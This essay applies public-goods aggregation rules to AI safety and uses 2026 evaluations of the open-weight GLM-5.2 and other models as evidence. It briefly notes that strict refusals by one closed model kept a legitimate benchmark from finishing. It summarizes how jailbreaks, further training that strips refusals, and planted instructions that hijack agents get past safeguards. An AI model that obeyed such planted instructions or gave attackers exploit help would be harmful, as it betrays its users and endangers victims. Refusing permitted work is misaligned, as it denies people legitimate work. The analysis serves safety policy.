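# Which AI safety properties are only as strong as their weakest contributor, and which add up

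## How separate efforts combine into shared safety

Economists call something a public good if nobody can be excluded from its benefits and one person's use leaves no less for others. A stable climate and the absence of smallpox are public goods. Ocean fish are not, because a fish that one boat catches is gone for the others. A satellite network is not one either, because its owner can cut off customers who do not pay.

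Much of what people want from AI safety fits the definition of a public good. When AI systems reliably decline to help someone build a weapon, the possible victims are safer whether or not they have ever used such a system. They are also safer when a developer keeps a dangerous ability from general release, when somebody able to respond notices an attempt at misuse, or when an engineer fixes a software flaw before a criminal finds it. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a March 2025 paper led from Oxford, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues write that the knowledge from safety research often behaves like a public good, but the computing power, money and specialists that go into it do not.

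Public goods are prone to free riding, which means enjoying the good while leaving others to pay for it. A developer bears the whole cost of its own precautions but shares the benefit with everyone, including rivals, so it has reason to do less than would be best for all. How bad this gets depends on how the separate efforts combine, which economists call the aggregation rule (or "aggregation technology", or "social composition function"). Theorists traditionally assumed that contributions add up, until Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, worked out what happens when the smallest or largest contribution sets the level for everyone.

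### Four rules and a one-unit test

Here, x₁ to xₙ are the efforts of n contributors, and G is the level of the good that they all enjoy. For a summation good, G is the total of the efforts. Cuts in greenhouse gases work this way, because cutting a tonne has the same effect anywhere. If some contributors' units count for more than others', G is a weighted sum. For a weakest-link good, G equals the smallest effort. For a best-shot good, G equals the largest. Diverting a comet is a best-shot good, because once one mission succeeds, a second adds nothing. A threshold good yields no benefit until contributions reach a set level. Sandler (2023) gives early warning of tsunamis as an example in *Global Public Goods*, a presentation to the United Nations. Some thresholds depend on the number of participants instead of the amount they contribute.

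One way to tell these rules apart is to raise one contributor's effort by a unit, keep everyone else's fixed, and see whether the shared level changes, then repeat the test with a different contributor. Suppose five developers make efforts of 8, 8, 8, 8 and 2.

| Rule | Formula | Level at 8, 8, 8, 8, 2 | The lowest goes from 2 to 3 | One of the highest goes from 8 to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | G = x₁ + … + xₙ | 34 | 35 | 35 |
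| Weakest-link | G = min(x₁, …, xₙ) | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Best-shot | G = max(x₁, …, xₙ) | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Threshold at 35 | G = x₁ + … + xₙ if that is at least 35, otherwise 0 | 0 | 35 | 35 |

Raising the lowest effort increases both the total and the minimum, while raising the highest increases both the total and the maximum. Testing only one of these changes is therefore not enough. If safety improves when the weakest contributor does more, the property could be a weakest-link good, which depends on the minimum, or a summation good, which depends on the total.

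The test can mislead in two situations. If the threshold were 40 instead of 35, neither change in the table would do anything, although six units together would supply the good. And if two developers were at 2, raising only one would leave the minimum unchanged, which could be mistaken for proof that the laggards do not matter. In such cases, the test should use a larger change or change several contributors together.

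### The island dike and the milder forms

Hirshleifer's own example was a low-lying island he named Anarchia. Each resident builds a dike along their own stretch of coast, and when the sea rises, it comes in over the lowest dike and floods everybody. Building a dike higher than the lowest neighbour's adds no protection.

Two papers challenge the island example. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, point out that islands are not flat, so a higher dike on one stretch may still help even if another stretch stays low. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, makes a more basic objection, which is that residents can enclose their own land. Suppose two people each own half of a square island. If one encloses their own half, they build the equivalent of three sides of the island and stay dry whatever the neighbour does. The neighbour can then use the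 inner wall and needs to build only two more sides. Together they have built five sides, where a common dike around the coast would have taken four. They still have reason to act together, partly because a common dike takes less building, but it is no longer true that everyone gets only the minimum level of protection.

Brooks's complaint also applies to AI wherever potential victims can protect themselves. A bank that hardens its own systems depends less on every AI developer's precautions. But individuals have little or no way to protect themselves against an engineered epidemic, so their safety still depends on the least careful developer.

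Pure minima and pure maxima are rare, and economists have named the cases in between. Richard Cornes introduced them in *Dyke maintenance and other stories* (1993). The smallest contribution counts most in a weaker-link good and the largest counts most in a better-shot good, but in both the other contributions still add something. Arce and Sandler's formal definition uses the one-unit test. Suppose contributor j gives less than contributor i. The good is weaker-link if an increase from j raises benefits by more than an equal increase from i. It is better-shot if the increase from i raises benefits by at least as much as the one from j. They give the polio vaccines as an example of a better-shot good, since Salk's and Sabin's were both useful, though one would have been enough to protect people.

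Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, fit the whole range into one formula:

G = (β₁x₁^ρ + … + βₙxₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weights β set how much each contributor counts, and the exponent ρ sets how well one contributor's effort can substitute for another's. At ρ = 1, the formula is a weighted sum. As ρ falls below 1, low contributions matter more, and in the limit G equals the smallest contribution. As ρ rises above 1, high contributions matter more, and in the limit G equals the largest. With the five efforts from the table, equal weights of one fifth and ρ = −1, G is 5.00. One more unit of effort from the lowest developer raises G to 6.00, while one more from one of the highest raises it to only 5.07. With ρ = 2, G starts at 7.21, and rises to 7.28 if the lowest developer adds the unit or 7.44 if one of the highest does.

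The two treatments differ in a way that matters for AI. When ρ is negative, Cornes and Hartley set G to zero if any contributor gives nothing, however much the others give. Arce and Sandler allow a lone contributor to achieve something. The label "weaker-link" covers both cases, so it takes evidence to determine whether a single developer with no safeguards cancels everyone else's work or only reduces its effect.

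### What each contributor chooses

The rules so far describe what efforts produce, but not how much effort each person will make. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* models that choice for people who look after a shared computer system. Each contributor i chooses an effort xᵢ, which costs cᵢ per unit. The system works with probability P(F(x)), where F is the aggregation rule and P rises with F, but more slowly as F grows. A working system is worth vᵢ to contributor i, whose expected payoff is vᵢP(F(x)) − cᵢxᵢ. Everyone chooses at the same time, and the predicted outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of efforts where nobody can gain by changing only their own.

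In this example, P = 1 − exp(−F), so zero effort gives zero protection and each further unit removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. There are five developers, each with v = 1 and a unit cost of 0.1.

Under summation, a developer keeps adding effort while the next small amount brings in more than it costs. This stops when exp(−F) = 0.1, so total effort F is ln 10, about 2.30, and the system works with probability 0.90. Each developer's benefit depends only on the total, so a unit of effort from another developer fully replaces a unit of its own, and the equilibrium doesn't determine how the total is divided. For example, if the other four already supply 2.30 between them, the fifth does best to supply nothing.

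Free riding also makes total effort too low. If we count the benefit to all five developers, more effort is worth its cost until 5 × exp(−F) = 0.1, which gives a total of 3.91 and a success probability of 0.98. Free riding leaves a one-in-ten chance of failure, when reducing it to one in fifty would have been worth the money. The gap widens with more developers of the same sort, because the equilibrium probability stays at 0.90 while the level that would be best for all of them keeps rising.

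Now suppose that shared safety depends only on the lowest effort any developer makes. A developer gains nothing by exceeding the lowest effort among the others, and if it does less than that, it lowers everyone's safety. Its best response is to match that lowest effort, up to the 2.30 it would choose for itself. Free riding in the ordinary sense disappears, because a developer that slacks suffers along with the others. Hirshleifer thought this could explain why people act unselfishly in disasters, when survival may depend on each person doing their part.

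The problem becomes one of expectations instead of free riding, because every common level of effort from 0 to 2.30 is a Nash equilibrium. If all five developers expect the others to do nothing, each does best by doing nothing, and the system is certain to fail. The best equilibrium gives a 0.90 chance that the system doesn't fail. With identical developers, this is also the best outcome for the group, because one more unit of effort from each of the five costs 0.5 in total and benefits all five, which is the same trade-off each developer faces alone.

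Contributors may not reach the best equilibrium, although Hirshleifer and Varian both think it natural to expect that they will. Cornes and Hartley model the weakest-link good as the limit of increasingly severe weaker-link goods, each with a single equilibrium, and the equilibrium they reach in the limit is typically not the best one. Laboratory experiments have not supported Hirshleifer and Varian's expectation either. The figure of 0.90 is therefore best read as a ceiling.

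When safety depends on the weakest contributor, one developer with higher costs lowers the best equilibrium. Suppose one of the five developers has a unit cost of 0.5, perhaps because it is small and has no safety staff. It chooses to stop at ln 2, about 0.69, and the others have no reason to go further, so the probability in the best equilibrium falls from 0.90 to 0.50. Under summation, the high-cost developer contributes nothing, but the probability stays at 0.90 because the other four make up the total.

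A 0.50 probability that the system works is well below what is best for the group. If every developer supplies one more unit, the total cost is 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 and all five benefit, so the social optimum is where 5 × exp(−x) = 0.9. Each developer then supplies 1.71, and the system works with probability 0.82. In moving from 0.50 to 0.82, each of the four low-cost developers gains about 0.22, while the high-cost one loses about 0.19. The four could easily cover that loss from their gains, but the payment will not happen by itself, and they cannot get the same result by spending the money on their own systems.

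Varian concludes that adding contributors tends to make a system more reliable under summation and less reliable under weakest-link. This is because the lowest unit cost in the group determines the outcome under summation, while the highest determines it under weakest-link. Suppose each developer's cost is drawn at random, uniformly between 0.1 and 0.5. With one developer, expected reliability is 0.70 under either rule. With five, it is 0.83 under summation and 0.57 in the best weakest-link equilibrium. With twenty, the figures are 0.88 and 0.52. Reliability falls under weakest-link even though the newcomers are no worse on average than the firms already in the industry.

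The order in which people act matters as well. When contributors to a weakest-link good move one after another and can see what came before, the poor equilibria drop out, since each knows that the next will match any effort up to its own limit. Under summation, moving in turn can do harm. Take two developers with unit costs of 0.1 and 0.3. If they choose together, the cheaper one does all the work and reliability is 0.90. If the cheaper one can commit itself first, it compares doing the work, for a payoff of 0.67, with doing nothing and leaving the other to reach 0.70 alone. It does nothing. (Varian also finds that the two rules call for different kinds of legal liability.)

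Hirshleifer found that people provide too little of a best-shot good, and that the shortfall is worse than under summation. In Varian's model the two cases give the same result, with one contributor providing everything. They seem to differ because Varian leaves out how income affects what people are willing to contribute, which earlier writers on public goods had emphasized. Neither analysis gives much reason to expect that several able contributors will sort out among themselves who goes ahead, which Sandler lists as a separate coordination problem.

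The milder forms bring some free riding back. Arce and Sandler show this with two players, each of whom can give 0, 1 or 2 units at a cost of 2 per unit. In one example, each player receives a benefit of 2 if only one player gives a unit, 4 if both give one, and 8 if both give two. This game has seven equilibria, including all three outcomes in which the players give equal amounts. In another example, the first lone unit brings 3 and later units bring less, though the total at two units each is still 8. This game has only two equilibria, and in both of them one player gives a single unit and the other gives nothing. Their payoffs are 1 and 3, though each would have had 4 if both had given two units. The good is weaker-link in both examples, so contributors may leave the work to each other even where the effort of whoever gives least counts most. They will do so if the first effort by anyone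 already secures much of the benefit.

### Accidents and adversaries

The aggregation rule depends on the threat as well as on the good. Imagine that four AI developers' systems each handle 99 in 100 hazardous questions safely, while a fifth developer's system handles only 50 in 100 safely but has 1 per cent of the users. If people who mean no harm are spread across the five systems in proportion to those user shares, about 1.5 per cent of their hazardous questions are handled unsafely, which is a weighted average. Somebody who means harm goes to the fifth system and gets what they want half the time.

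Halving the failures at the four popular systems would reduce accidents almost exactly as much as bringing the fifth system up to their standard. Either change cuts the overall failure rate to about 1 per cent. But if a person deliberately chooses the weakest system, the first change has no effect, while the second cuts their success rate from 50 per cent to 1 per cent. Even with the same systems and safeguards, safety against accidents is therefore a weighted sum across the systems, while safety against that person is the minimum among them.

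*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) proves that the best way to spend a limited budget on defending physical sites depends on the kind of threat. If the threat is random, the best policy is to concentrate spending on the sites where it has the highest impact, but if an opponent picks the target, it is to spread spending to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites. Adam Gleave of the research nonprofit FAR.AI made a similar point about AI in the *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, saying that for many risks "we're only as safe as the least safe model", because bad actors drift towards the most vulnerable one.

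Attackers can also look for weak points within a single system. According to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed about 7 per cent of the time, so a persistent attacker would be much more likely to get through than someone who tried once.

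Shared safety falls to the level of the weakest system only if an adversary can find that system, gain access to it and get useful help from it. A system that isn't capable enough to help with a weapon is not a weak link, even if it readily complies. Varian adds to his model an attacker whose effort cancels the defender's, and compares each side's cost of effort relative to what it has at stake. If the defender's relative cost is lower, the attacker gives up. If it is higher, the defender has to make as much effort as it can and the attacker keeps attacking. The weakest link therefore only needs to be strong enough to make an attack not worth the effort.

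How easily an adversary can get access to the weakest system depends a good deal on how developers release their models. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, while people can use a closed model only through a service its developer controls. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes, and users can get around its built-in safeguards by training it further. In late 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so their lower capability gives only temporary protection.

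### Sorting the parts of AI safety

People who study AI have borrowed these distinctions for some time. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021) summarizes a review of the field by Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum, which asked how far an outcome depends on a single actor and how far on many. Blomquist and colleagues go further and match parts of AI safety to three of the rules. They place the joint development of standards for safety assessment under "aggregate efforts", basic safety capabilities and monitoring in every jurisdiction under "weakest link", and research breakthroughs under "single best-shot". They offer this as a way of thinking about strategy, without measurements to support it, and all three placements look less settled under the one-unit test.

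Drafting standards looks additive because another competent team writing and checking test procedures makes the result somewhat better, whichever country the team comes from. But Blomquist and colleagues want broad participation for another reason, to avoid "regulatory flight", the movement of AI developers to places with lighter rules. Avoiding it depends on making the most lenient jurisdiction stricter. A country that is already strict and becomes stricter may add nothing, or may even push a developer out. Summation therefore describes only the writing of a standard, while getting everyone to apply it can follow a different rule.

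The same division applies to breakthroughs. If one laboratory finds a way to prove that a program behaves as intended, everyone can use the discovery, and the runner-up's effort was mostly unnecessary. Discovery is therefore best-shot, or better-shot if the runner-up's method works where the winner's does not. But a technique protects only the systems in which developers install it. If an adversary looks for the one developer that did not install it, even the best discovery leaves the weakest protection unchanged. Extra effort at the leading laboratory improves the technique available to everyone, while extra effort at the laggard strengthens the defenses an attacker faces.

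Blomquist and colleagues justify the weakest-link placement by reasoning that unsafe development anywhere could create risks for everyone. This is persuasive where the danger can spread and someone is looking for gaps to exploit. It is less persuasive for a jurisdiction where nobody builds or runs capable systems, since extra effort there changes little. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) takes a similar view of networks of AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf and deal with one another. It concludes that compliance by the major actors is insufficient, so the usual regulatory strategy of concentrating on the most influential firms is backwards. It also blames ordinary underinvestment, in which each actor bears the full burden of its effort but gets only a fraction of the benefit. In Varian's model, that kind of underinvestment does not arise when contributors are identical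 and safety depends only on the lowest effort. Effort falls short there because contributors expect too little of each other or, if effort is more burdensome for some than for others, because one of them finds it too burdensome. Both diagnoses can be right only if safety depends partly on the weakest contributor and partly on total effort, and someone would then have to find out how much it depends on each.

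Monitoring is the hardest to classify. Sandler lists the surveillance of disease outbreaks as weakest-link, while Arce and Sandler list atmospheric monitoring and treaty verification as better-shot. Blomquist and colleagues classify monitoring as weakest-link but leave the classification of AI monitoring systems as a question for further research. These answers need not conflict, because the observers see different things. One good instrument can sample air that has mixed across borders, and a second adds a little accuracy. A clinic sees only the patients who come to it, so an outbreak in a district without a clinic goes unseen however good the clinics are elsewhere. An AI company that monitors its own customers is in the same position as a clinic, unless it shares what it sees.

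## Refusing dangerous requests: GLM-5.2 beside closed models

Refusal robustness, or how reliably an AI system declines dangerous requests, seems to be a weakest-link good, because someone who is refused help with a break-in by one system can try another. Whether it behaves like one in practice depends on how much systems differ in what they refuse, and on whether the permissive ones are useful to an attacker. Some of the best evidence on both points concerns GLM-5.2, an open-weight language model that the Beijing company Z.ai released on June 16, 2026.

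### Three evaluations of one model

The fullest account is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluates AI models for the US government. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. It rated the model's cyber ability as about equal to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model that the US company Anthropic had released in February.

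CAISI sent GLM-5.2 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, including sabotage, evading defenses and writing exploits (code that uses a software flaw to make a program do what the attacker wants). Many cyber tasks also have innocent uses, so CAISI gave each request a plainly malicious or unauthorized purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, both with and without jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a refusal). CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model and kept the most effective one, but even that tended to make GLM-5.2's answers less detailed.

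In a separate test, CAISI measured whether models would build exploits from start to finish. It used ten tasks from ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of the software and the patch that fixes it, and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. Models could send up to 300 messages per task. CAISI counted how many each model sent before the model or its filters refused to continue, and found that GLM-5.2 never refused.

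CAISI also asked sensitive questions about biology. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the US models, and in more detail, but fewer than the other Chinese models. CAISI did not score whether the answers were correct, so the test measures willingness to help but not how useful the help was.

According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI reported in August that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive-cyber tasks and none of its biology tasks, which were "dual-use" (useful for good or bad ends). Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it.

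The findings that GLM-5.2 "refused most" and "refused none" mostly describe different requests. CAISI's 30 requests had an openly bad purpose, while its exploit-building tasks stated no such purpose and resembled security engineers' everyday work. On the exploit tasks, CAISI's results matched SaferAI's, and CAISI concludes that GLM-5.2's safeguards do not fully prevent help with attacks when the request isn't overtly malicious. Refusals that depend on a stated bad purpose protect mainly against people who state one, so the ten exploit tasks are better evidence about protection than the 30 requests. The biology results are harder to reconcile because GLM-5.2 refused some of CAISI's questions. The most likely reason for the difference is that CAISI chose questions for their sensitivity, while SaferAI's tasks had legitimate uses.

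Results also depend on which version of a model an evaluator tests. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers with no extra filters. It tested the closed models' safeguards through their developers' services, as the public uses them, including any classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers). This is the right comparison for public safety, because anyone can run GLM-5.2 without filters. But it doesn't assess Z.ai's own hosted service, which CAISI did not test and warns might give different results. Two evaluations of "GLM-5.2" can therefore produce different results without either being wrong if one uses the service and the other uses the download.

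The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested GLM-5.2 and found that safeguards hardly hindered its testing. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, explains that monitoring, classifiers and bans on abusive users work only while the developer controls access to the model. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer impose these safeguards on private copies or fix gaps in them there. The only safeguards left are the refusals trained into the model, which users can often undo. CAISI tested no altered copies of GLM-5.2, so it presents its results as a lower bound on how easy the model is to misuse.

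### A minimum over the systems that are capable enough

To simplify SaferAI's finding, suppose that Opus 4.7 always refuses to help build an exploit and GLM-5.2 never refuses. If GLM-5.2 is capable of helping with an attack, Anthropic could double its spending on refusals without making the victim any safer.

Those refusals still protect the public against attacks that Opus 4.7 could assist and GLM-5.2 could not, but there are fewer such attacks as open-weight models catch up. AISI put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier in December.

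The weakest-link formula can be refined to leave out systems that are not capable enough to help. Let kᵢ be the capability of system i, and let rᵢ be the probability that it withholds help from somebody determined to get it. If a particular harm requires capability K, the protection that refusals give against it is

R(K) = min { rᵢ : kᵢ ≥ K },

where the minimum runs over the systems that the person can reach. If no system is capable enough, R is 1, because no AI can give the help that the harm requires.

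Suppose there are two closed systems, A and B, and an open one, C. System A has a capability of 90 and refuses 98 per cent of dangerous requests. System B has a capability of 80 and refuses 95 per cent. System C has a capability of 60 and refuses only 10 per cent. C's developer then releases a successor with a capability of 75 and the same refusal rate as C.

| Capability the harm requires | Protection while C is at 60 | What sets it | Protection once C's successor is at 75 | What sets it |
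|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.10 | C | 0.10 | C and its successor |
| 70 | 0.95 | B | 0.10 | C's successor |
| 85 | 0.98 | A | 0.98 | A |

For the harm that requires a capability of 70, making C stricter would achieve nothing at first, while making B stricter would help. When the successor arrives, protection drops from 0.95 to 0.10, although nobody has weakened a safeguard. From then on, protection against this harm depends only on the successor's refusals. The most capable system, A, never sets the level of protection. The Next Web quotes Henry Papadatos of SaferAI making the general point: "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk."

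AISI's tests show where GLM-5.2 stood relative to one such threshold. In a simulated company network of about 20 machines, AISI set models a 32-step attack that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, so its willingness did not yet matter for a harm that needs an AI to carry out all 32 steps alone. A single new release can be enough to cross such a threshold. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on a test of taking full control of a program. GLM-5.2 scored zero, its successor GLM-5.3 scored 4 per cent, and a model that Anthropic had kept from general release scored 6 per cent.

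How capable a model must be to be dangerous also depends on who is using it. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes GLM-5.2 as strong at analyzing compiled programs and developing custom exploits, though the model left some challenges unsolved. A skilled attacker could do the missing steps personally, while a novice would need a model that does everything. GLM-5.2 could therefore be a weak link for experienced criminals while still being of little use to beginners.

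A model's usefulness to attackers also grows gradually with its capability, and CAISI's capability scores allow a rough calculation of the effect. ExploitBench gives points for partial progress, from reproducing a crash up to running code of the attacker's choosing. With the closed models' outer safeguards switched off, Opus 4.8 earned 38.1 per cent of the points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 earned 40.7. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4. If points measured usefulness to an attacker, an Opus 4.8 that blocked 44 per cent of exploit work, or a GPT-5.5 that blocked 47 per cent, would be no more useful than a GLM-5.2 that blocked nothing. Blocking more than that would add no protection against an attacker who could use GLM-5.2 instead. The assumption is generous to GLM-5.2, since half an exploit is often useless. But the calculation shows that a permissive model can become an attacker's best option well before it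 is as capable as the leading models.

Banning the open release of a permissive model that is below the capability threshold for every serious harm would give up its benefits without improving safety. *Beyond the Binary* proposes tiered release, with openness depending on a rigorous risk assessment. This fits the capability condition, provided that the assessment leaves a margin for underestimates and later improvements. AISI did not try to draw out the full capabilities of the open models it tested, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. People who download a model can also go on improving how they use it for years.

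The refined rule still has one gap, because people can combine individually safe systems to do harm that none of them would assist with alone.

### Who bears the loss

Economists who study computer security have a model that looks much like this one. In *Secure or Insure?*, Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008) added a "weakest target" game to the older weakest-link and best-shot games. In the new game, the attacker strikes whoever has the least protection and leaves everyone else unharmed. A companion paper, *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments*, applies the game to attacks ranging from insider threats to very aggressive worms.

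In such a game, each firm has a strong incentive to outspend the other. Suppose an attack costs its victim 100, a unit of protection costs 10, and the attacker strikes the less protected of two firms, or picks at random if they are equal. If both firms have three units, each has a one-in-two chance of losing 100. Either can escape by paying for a fourth unit, which sends the attacker to the other firm. The other firm then has reason to buy a fifth. This continues until protection costs about as much as the attack would, at which point one firm does better to buy nothing. Its rival can then cut back to a single unit and still be the safer of the two, and the race starts again, so no pair of choices is stable. The two firms together gain nothing from the spending, because the attacker always strikes one of them.

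In AI misuse, the attacker also looks for the least protected system, but the loss falls mainly on people other than its developer. If a criminal uses GLM-5.2 to break into a hospital, the hospital and its patients suffer the direct harm, though Z.ai may lose some reputation or face a lawsuit or new regulation. Developers therefore mostly lack the strong pressure that players in the weakest-target game have to avoid being the least protected.

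In the previous section's example of five identical developers, safety was worth 1 to each developer, and the best weakest-link equilibrium gave a 0.90 probability of safety. If outsiders bear most of the harm, so that safety is worth only 0.2 to each developer, the probability falls to 0.50. If safety is worth no more to each developer than the 0.1 cost of a unit of effort, they make no effort. Varian's model rules out ordinary underinvestment among identical contributors, but it can occur when the main beneficiaries are not contributors.

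Grossklags and colleagues also let players choose between self-protection, which makes a successful attack less likely, and self-insurance, such as keeping backups, which reduces the losses from one. In their games, the same player pays for both and can trade one off against the other. With AI misuse, the hospital can keep backups and harden its own network, but it cannot buy stricter refusals from the AI developer because it isn't that developer's customer.

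CAISI's report includes a case of each kind. Besides misuse, CAISI tested "agent hijacking", in which an outsider plants instructions in an email, calendar event or document so that an AI agent works for the outsider instead of its user. None of the public attacks CAISI tried succeeded against GLM-5.2. Under automated attacks that adapted to each model, it held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the US closed ones. A hijacked agent harms the person running it, so customers have a reason to prefer a model that resists. They have much less reason to care whether it refuses to help attack strangers. GLM-5.2 did better on hijacking than on misuse, as we would expect from these incentives, but one model is weak evidence and the two problems also differ technically.

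### Misusers who stay where they are

The minimum is the right measure for a misuser who compares systems and picks the most permissive one that is good enough. Many misusers don't do this. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) commends OpenAI for its regular reports on disrupting malicious uses of its systems. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* cites Anthropic's accounts of hackers who worked with AI agents, including in a cyber-espionage campaign. These people were using closed models, whose developers could catch them.

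Such reports cannot show how common it is for people who misuse AI to stay with closed models. A company can describe only the misuse it sees, and nobody can write the same report about private copies of GLM-5.2. Much of the reported misuse also happened before any open-weight model was this capable. Saxe expects private use to appeal to organized criminals, who could run several intrusions at once without a provider monitoring them.

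Some practical obstacles keep people on closed services. GLM-5.2 has 750 billion parameters, and CAISI ran it on data-center processors, which a casual misuser does not have at home. Renting access is cheap, however. AISI estimated that one long run of its simulated attack would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, at the developers' list prices. But the $46 is Z.ai's price, and Z.ai's customers are subject to whatever safeguards it runs. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that thousands of copies of open models without their safeguards already circulate, so lack of skill is a weaker barrier than it may seem.

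How much these habits matter depends on the share of misusers who do shop around. Take two systems that are both capable enough for some harm. A popular closed one withholds help 95 per cent of the time, and an open one withholds it 10 per cent of the time. Among misusers who stay with the system they know, nine in ten use the closed one. If s is the share who shop around, the protection from refusals is

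R = s × 0.10 + (1 − s) × (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10).

With s at 0.2, protection is 0.71, far above the minimum of 0.10. Raising refusal by one percentage point adds 0.72 points to protection if done at the closed system and 0.28 if done at the open one. With s at 0.8, protection is only 0.25, and the same improvements add 0.18 and 0.82 points. The two improvements add the same amount when s is four ninths, or about 0.44. Above that, refusal is a weaker-link good by Arce and Sandler's definition, since extra effort at the less protective system, the open one, adds more protection. Below it, effort at the closed system adds more because most misusers are there, and refusal behaves more like a weighted sum.

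The share should be measured by harm rather than by number of people. In mass fraud, thousands of opportunists each do a little damage, and many of them will use whatever is already on their phones. Stricter refusals at the most popular services would prevent much of that damage, even with GLM-5.2 available. An engineered epidemic needs only one group to succeed, and a capable group will probably have looked at more than one system. The overall protection from refusals is then close to that of the model that refuses least, however few such groups there are.

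### Failures that a developer can repair

Closed models also give dangerous help at times, and some refuse less than open ones do. *Stanford's HELM AIR Benchmark* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) lists safety scores out of 1 from late 2025. xAI's closed model Grok-4 scored 0.40, below two open-weight models, Z.ai's earlier GLM-4.5-Air at 0.55 and Alibaba's Qwen3 at 0.79. *aiXamine* (2026) likewise finds that the strongest open-weight models match or exceed closed ones on safety alignment. Among models used as their developers supply them, the weakest link could well be a closed one.

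Determined testers have also jailbroken the better closed models. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests, in Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*, AISI found universal jailbreaks for the cyber abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol within hours. OpenAI says it dealt with them before the public release. It could do that because it controls every copy the public uses.

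How long a weak link lasts depends on whether the developer can repair it. Suppose that five closed models are capable enough to help cause some harm, that each has a working jailbreak on 5 per cent of days, and that their failures are independent. An attacker who can find any working jailbreak will succeed on about 23 per cent of days (1 − 0.95⁵). That is much higher than the 5 per cent for any single model, so refusal is a weakest-link property even among closed models. If all five developers made repairs twice as fast, the figure would fall to about 12 per cent. If a capable open model with no safeguards were also available, the attacker would succeed every day, however quickly the closed models were repaired.

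### What defenders gain

Open models also help people who defend computer systems. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model the security firm Graphistry had tested that it would recommend for near-frontier security work. *A SoK for SoCs* (2026) tests the model on threat intelligence, the information about attacks that organizations collect and share. GLM-5.2 did as well as closed models at removing confidential details from reports and at matching an attacker's actions to known techniques. It was weaker at picking out the technical traces of an attack, where only about half of what it flagged was right. Running all four of the paper's experiments cost about $75 with GLM-5.2, $84 with GPT-5.5 and $207 with Opus 4.8.

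Privacy may matter more to defenders than price. In the survey that *A SoK for SoCs* draws on, 13 of 18 practitioners raised data privacy as an obstacle to using AI, while 6 raised cost. An organization that used a closed model to strip secrets from an incident report would first have to send those secrets to the model's provider. If it ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, it would not have to send the report to anyone. Strict refusals can also hinder defenders. SaferAI had a legitimate reason to run its cyber benchmark but could not finish it with Opus 4.7, and a company testing its own software may have the same trouble.

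In the refined rule, defenders who fix flaws and harden networks raise K, the capability an attack requires. If they raise it faster than permissive models improve, those models drop out of the minimum again and closed developers' refusals regain their effect. The people quoted by The Next Web disagree about whether defenders can move that fast. Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Clem Delangue, its chief executive, argues that once defenders have built something that works against one attack, they can reuse it against millions of others. Papadatos thinks this is overstated, because hospitals can't change their tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

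Papadatos's objection is stronger for biology. A software company can send a patch to every user within days, but developing a vaccine and giving it to a whole population takes far longer. The level of capability that a biological attack requires will therefore rise slowly, if it rises at all, and a permissive model that reaches it is likely to remain the weakest link for a long time.

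## Holding back a capability: Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 and the cryptography findings

If a developer doubts that a dangerous model's refusals will hold, it can keep the model from most people. In 2026, Anthropic held back a model, Z.ai held back a model's weights, and Anthropic and OpenAI held back findings about weaknesses in widely used cryptography.

### Three decisions to hold back

On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on sale (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Selected organizations could use it for defense through a program called Project Glasswing. Writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) describe Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Anthropic expected many other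 models to acquire this ability, so it restricted access to give defenders a head start. Those defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

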